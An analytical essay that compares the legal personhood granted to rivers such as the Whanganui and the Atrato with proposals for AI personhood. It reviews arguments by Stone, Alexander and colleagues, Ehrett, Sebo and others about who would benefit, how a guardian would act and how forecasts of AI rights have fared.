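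In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted "citizenship" to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Some people treat this as a breakthrough. Gellers credits the announcement with drawing attention to robots' legal status, but quotes critics who called it a "careful piece of marketing" and, in the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's words, "obviously bullshit".

There is a legal reason to agree with the critics. A state normally recognises somebody as a person before making them a citizen, and Alexander and colleagues explain that this recognition brings basic rights, including freedom from slavery. If Sophia had received those rights, Hanson Robotics could no longer have owned the robot. There is no evidence that the company gave up ownership, or that anyone became able to go to a Saudi court over harm to Sophia. If nobody can enforce Sophia's citizenship, it does not meet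 even Stone's minimum requirement for a legal right.

### Why a river's personhood may not help a robot

Alexander and colleagues object that people who argue from rivers to AI confuse two kinds of legal person. A company is a fictional person, which the law creates and can abolish. A human being is a non-fictional person, who exists whatever the law does and whom the law can only recognise. They put rivers with companies. On their account, the legal person is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the water. Parliament could abolish that organisation and the water would still flow, so the organisation and the water cannot be the same thing.

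This arrangement suits a river because all it needs is somebody who can sue. They write that "no one wants to marry the river", free it from bondage or let it make their business decisions, and the river isn't asking for any of these. They expect pressure for AI personhood to come from people who want to marry their companion robots, leave them money or set them free. Creating a company to represent a robot would do none of this. They compare the robot to a grandfather with an art supply business. A court can dissolve the business but not the grandfather. He can at least run his company because he is already a person, whereas a robot that was still legally an object could not control the company created in its name.

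A fictional person's rights are also easy to take away. Courts can dissolve a company, or ignore its separate existence and pursue its shareholders. A right not to be a slave would be worth little if the authorities could withdraw it whenever it became inconvenient. Other rights, such as voting, do not suit fictional persons, because somebody who controlled ten companies could cast ten extra votes. The special duties of a river's guardians grew out of a long relationship between a people and the water, and AI is too new to have such a relationship.

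Alexander and colleagues write that New Zealand's Act created two governing bodies as the legal persons, but the Act gives the rights to the river itself, and its representatives only exercise them. Nature can also have legal rights without a long relationship with one people. Spain's law rests on local attachment to the Mar Menor, without an Indigenous claim, and Ecuador's constitution protects forests that the plaintiff has never visited. Alexander and colleagues' main objection still holds, because a guardian could provide what people wanted for the rivers but would not be enough for someone who wanted a robot to be free.

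*Tool or Colleague?* challenges the comparison on different grounds, arguing that Stone treated standing as a tool that people had made and could use to act on their own environmental values. Recent arguments for AI often start instead from claims about what AI systems are, and then infer what society owes them. The essay traces these claims partly to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Treating a chess program as if it wanted to win makes its moves easier to predict, which helps a player beat it. It is a mistake to conclude from this that the program really has intentions.

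The way people describe machines can make that slide hard to notice. Ai-Da, a robot built in Britain, produces pictures that its promoters call self-portraits, and they photograph it in artists' smocks among its drawings. A writer who says that the robot looked in a mirror and drew "herself" has already assumed much of the case for treating it as a person, though nobody has shown that it is aware of anything.

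This is a good reply to anyone who says that AI must qualify because a river did. But the contrast between Stone and the AI theorists is too simple. In 1972 Stone wanted people to see nature and value it "for itself", and only later gave up part of that hope. Not all proposals for AI depend on what machines are, either, since the European Parliament was thinking about compensation. The essay also endorses the philosopher Mary Midgley's remark that nobody can treat something as both a tool and a colleague. But the law already treats subsidiaries in a similar way. A parent company owns its subsidiary and uses it for its own purposes, yet the subsidiary can make contracts and sue in its own name.

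### Who would benefit

Ehrett writes for the Institute for Family Studies, an American research group that promotes marriage and family life. He thinks that legal rights for AI are "a matter of time" in at least some jurisdictions, and wants courts and legislators to resist them. He sees two likely routes to such rights. Companies might claim their AI systems' output as their own protected speech, or lawyers might argue, as they have for chimpanzees, that an AI has the mental abilities of a person.

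On the second route, he expects the developers to become the AI's representatives in practice, because a model cannot exist outside the hardware it runs on. A company could then oppose a regulation that mainly threatened its profits by claiming to defend a helpless AI system. He also fears that personhood would make it harder to hold companies liable, remove the remaining stigma from relationships with chatbots, and teach people that intelligence is what makes someone a person. He argues that this last lesson would endanger people with intellectual disabilities.

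Ehrett says that law shapes what people value. This is close to the explanatory reading of Stone's argument, except that Ehrett fears the effect Stone hoped for. The evidence that rivers' rights have had such an effect is still weak. Ehrett's worry about disability is serious, but it does not apply to every argument for AI rights. Babies are already legal persons without passing an intelligence test, and the law could add a new kind of person without requiring everyone else to pass one.

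### Defenders of AI personhood

In *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood*, Sebo argues that the law should take a being's welfare into account, regardless of its intelligence, if there is a realistic chance that it can feel or otherwise matter morally. Researchers look for features that accompany feeling in humans and treat them as evidence, not proof, of feeling in other beings. In 2021 a London School of Economics report used this method on octopuses, crabs and their relatives, and the British government extended its animal sentience law to them the following year. Sebo would extend legal personhood to insects and some future AI systems on the same reasoning.

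The British example shows that a government will sometimes protect unfamiliar creatures before scientists are certain about them. But Britain did not make octopuses legal persons, so AI systems might get similar protection without personhood. The scale of the proposal is another difficulty, since by one estimate there are about 120 million insects for every human. Sebo grants that the law may never be able to give full status to every being that deserves it, and says his argument has few immediate practical implications.

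He also keeps his case separate from the rights of nature. He argues that individual beings deserve rights because they matter in themselves, whereas he associates the rights of nature with collectives and with benefits to others. He thinks the arguments for the rights of nature would make his conclusion easier to reach, but his case doesn't depend on their success for rivers.

Alexander and colleagues reject the river model but still favour recognising some future AI systems as non-fictional persons. They argue that the law should make sense as a whole, and that it will stop doing so if people treat robots as spouses and heirs while judges classify them as objects. They do not claim that these systems will be conscious. They suggest that the authorities could give a qualifying AI system an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate. Nobody knows exactly which systems should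 qualify, but Alexander and colleagues point out that the drafters of the 1951 Refugee Convention also disagreed deeply about who counted as a refugee and still produced a workable definition.

The comparison makes the problem look easier than it is, because the drafters disagreed about which human beings needed protection, but nobody doubted that refugees could suffer. The argument from coherence is also incomplete, because a legal system that consistently refuses to let anyone marry a robot or leave it a house can also be coherent. Alexander and colleagues cite slavery as an example of the incoherence of treating someone partly as a person and partly as a thing. Slavery was wrong because enslaved people were persons all along. People disagree about whether any AI system is a person, and consistency alone can't settle that.

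### What the rivers had that AI lacks

People organised to campaign for the Whanganui, the Atrato and the Mar Menor. AI has scholars who write about its rights and users who grow attached to it. Ehrett cites a survey in which a quarter of young American adults thought AI could replace real-life romantic relationships, and a tenth were open to friendship with an AI. These people might one day organise. For now, a user who complains about losing a favourite chatbot is, like Stone's landowner Jones, complaining about their own loss.

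Unlike a river, an AI system might also appear to speak for itself. Harris recounts that in 1960 the philosopher Michael Scriven suggested teaching a robot English, teaching it not to lie, and then asking whether it was a person. Scriven thought the first robot to answer yes would qualify. Today's chatbots can give either answer, depending partly on how their developers trained them. The answer is little help to a court without some way to confirm that the chatbot has learned not to lie.

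Ehrett notes that AI personhood could have far more money behind it than the campaign for chimpanzees did. But AI companies would probably fund the kind of personhood that does the AI the least good. A company might welcome an artificial person that could take the blame for an accident, but it would have little reason to want one that it couldn't own, copy or switch off.

A suitable guardian would also be hard to find. The Atrato's guardians include local communities, while the Ganges had only government officials. A developer acting as guardian of its own AI system would have a worse conflict of interest than Uttarakhand's officials, because it would profit from the system's work and could change the system's outputs about its treatment. A court could appoint an outsider instead, as Stone proposed for forests. An outsider can easily test a river's water but would need the developer's cooperation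 to examine a model on the developer's servers.

Rivers do not sign contracts or manage money, so on Kurki's checklist they need only the passive incidents of personhood, such as owning land and having somebody sue on their behalf. AI systems can already carry out tasks with little supervision, so legislators would also have to decide about the active incidents, such as making contracts without a representative. Mistakes in those decisions could be expensive for others. If an AI serving as a company director ordered a million dollars' worth of goods for a business with no assets, the suppliers might never be paid. The river grants do not show how giving such powers to a nonhuman would work, because they never involved them.

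The ability to act could help AI's claim to rights in one respect. New York courts rejected the chimpanzees' case partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, and an AI system with its own money might be able to pay its debts. Ehrett doubts that AI could ever be accountable in a fuller sense. He asks whether shutting down a model would be a death penalty, or whether a court could punish it by ordering retraining.

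It would also be hard to decide what counts as one AI system. Stone saw the same problem with rivers and remarked in footnote 26 that such choices were partly practical even for human beings, whose cells are always changing. The choice is much harder for a chatbot. The legal person might be the underlying model, one running copy of it or a single conversation. Alexander and colleagues add that a running copy can use servers in several cities, and that nobody knows whether a major update teaches the same individual something new or replaces it with another. A legislature can settle a river's boundaries with a map, but if it chose the wrong boundary for an AI, it might give a vote to every copy of a program or punish one system for what another had done.

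### For people's convenience or for the AI's sake

Lawmakers could make an AI system a legal person because doing so would be useful to human beings, as they have done with companies. New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person without deciding whether a river has feelings, so an AI system would not need to be conscious to become a legal person in this way.

But Parliament had a dispute over ownership to settle, and it is unclear whether AI presents a comparable problem. Alexander and colleagues think that existing law can cope with today's AI systems, although with some strain, and that making them persons would cause more trouble than it removed. They do identify one possible benefit, which is that promises made to an AI system might be more dependable if it could hold money in its own name. Researchers have tried offering Claude, Anthropic's AI system, incentives to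 cooperate on safety, and made donations to a charity of its "choosing". A trust run by people could probably hold the money instead, as the Whanganui's fund does for the river.

AI might also gain personhood for convenience without anyone calling it a new right. *Tool or Colleague?* reports that some scholars think limited liability companies are already flexible enough to give a computer program a legal status. That would resemble the history of trusts and partnerships, which seems to have shocked nobody. It would be a poor example of Stone's pattern, because the change would succeed by seeming too routine to oppose.

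Solum doubted that corporations were a good precedent for AI, because their rights seemed to depend on those of the human beings behind them. Stone had anticipated this objection in another footnote of the 1972 article. He thought that the more people learned about large firms, the more real the institutions looked and the more the individual human looked like a legal fiction. This is an interesting remark about power but a weak answer to the objection, because a firm may well outlast everyone who works for it, and have more power than they do, without having any experiences that could go well or badly.

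The river cases offer much less support for granting an AI personhood for its own sake. Stone and the drafters of Ecuador's constitution did value nature for itself, but most of the successful grants also served people who depended on the place or felt they belonged to it. Animals are a closer comparison, because the case for their rights rests on what they can experience. American courts have refused to recognise chimpanzees and elephants as persons, though Gellers notes a few victories for animals in Argentina, Colombia and India. An AI system would have a weaker case than an elephant, since hardly anyone doubts that an elephant can suffer.

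Success on one of these routes would not necessarily lead to success on the other. Alexander and colleagues argue that a fictional person can never become a non-fictional one, because the two kinds of person get their rights from different sources. That is true of the legal categories, but people's attitudes may not follow them. People used to seeing an AI system own property might find it easier to imagine that somebody could wrong it. The history of corporate personhood gives some reason to doubt this, since after two centuries people deal with companies every day and rarely worry about a company's feelings.

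### Forecasts of AI rights

People have predicted legal rights for machines for decades. Around 1970 the psychologist N. S. Sutherland expected that within fifty years people would be arguing over whether computers should have the vote. By 2020 academics were having a lively debate about robot rights, though votes were a small part of it. Marshal Willick, a practising attorney, went further in 1983. According to Harris, he thought that the law would acknowledge computers as persons, perhaps soon, and that a movement to emancipate them could succeed rapidly. He supported this with a list much like Stone's, including slaves, foetuses, children and corporations, but more than forty years later the law has not acknowledged computers as persons.

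Ehrett is a more interesting forecaster in one way, because he opposes the outcome he expects and so cannot be accused of wishful thinking. But opponents can exaggerate a threat, and his evidence is weak. He relies on a speech defence that the judge has not accepted, a European proposal that was not adopted and an essay that consists mostly of questions. He also says that AI personhood is not a foregone conclusion. He gives no date or probability, so his forecast would be difficult to disprove.

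Critics of the American bans cite a survey of AI researchers that includes numbers, but its questions were about inner experience, not legal rights. An AI system could have experiences for years without any court recognising them, as elephants have. A legislature could also make an AI system a legal person next year to simplify accounting, without believing that it felt anything. A useful forecast would have to specify which right AI systems would gain, who could enforce it and by what date.
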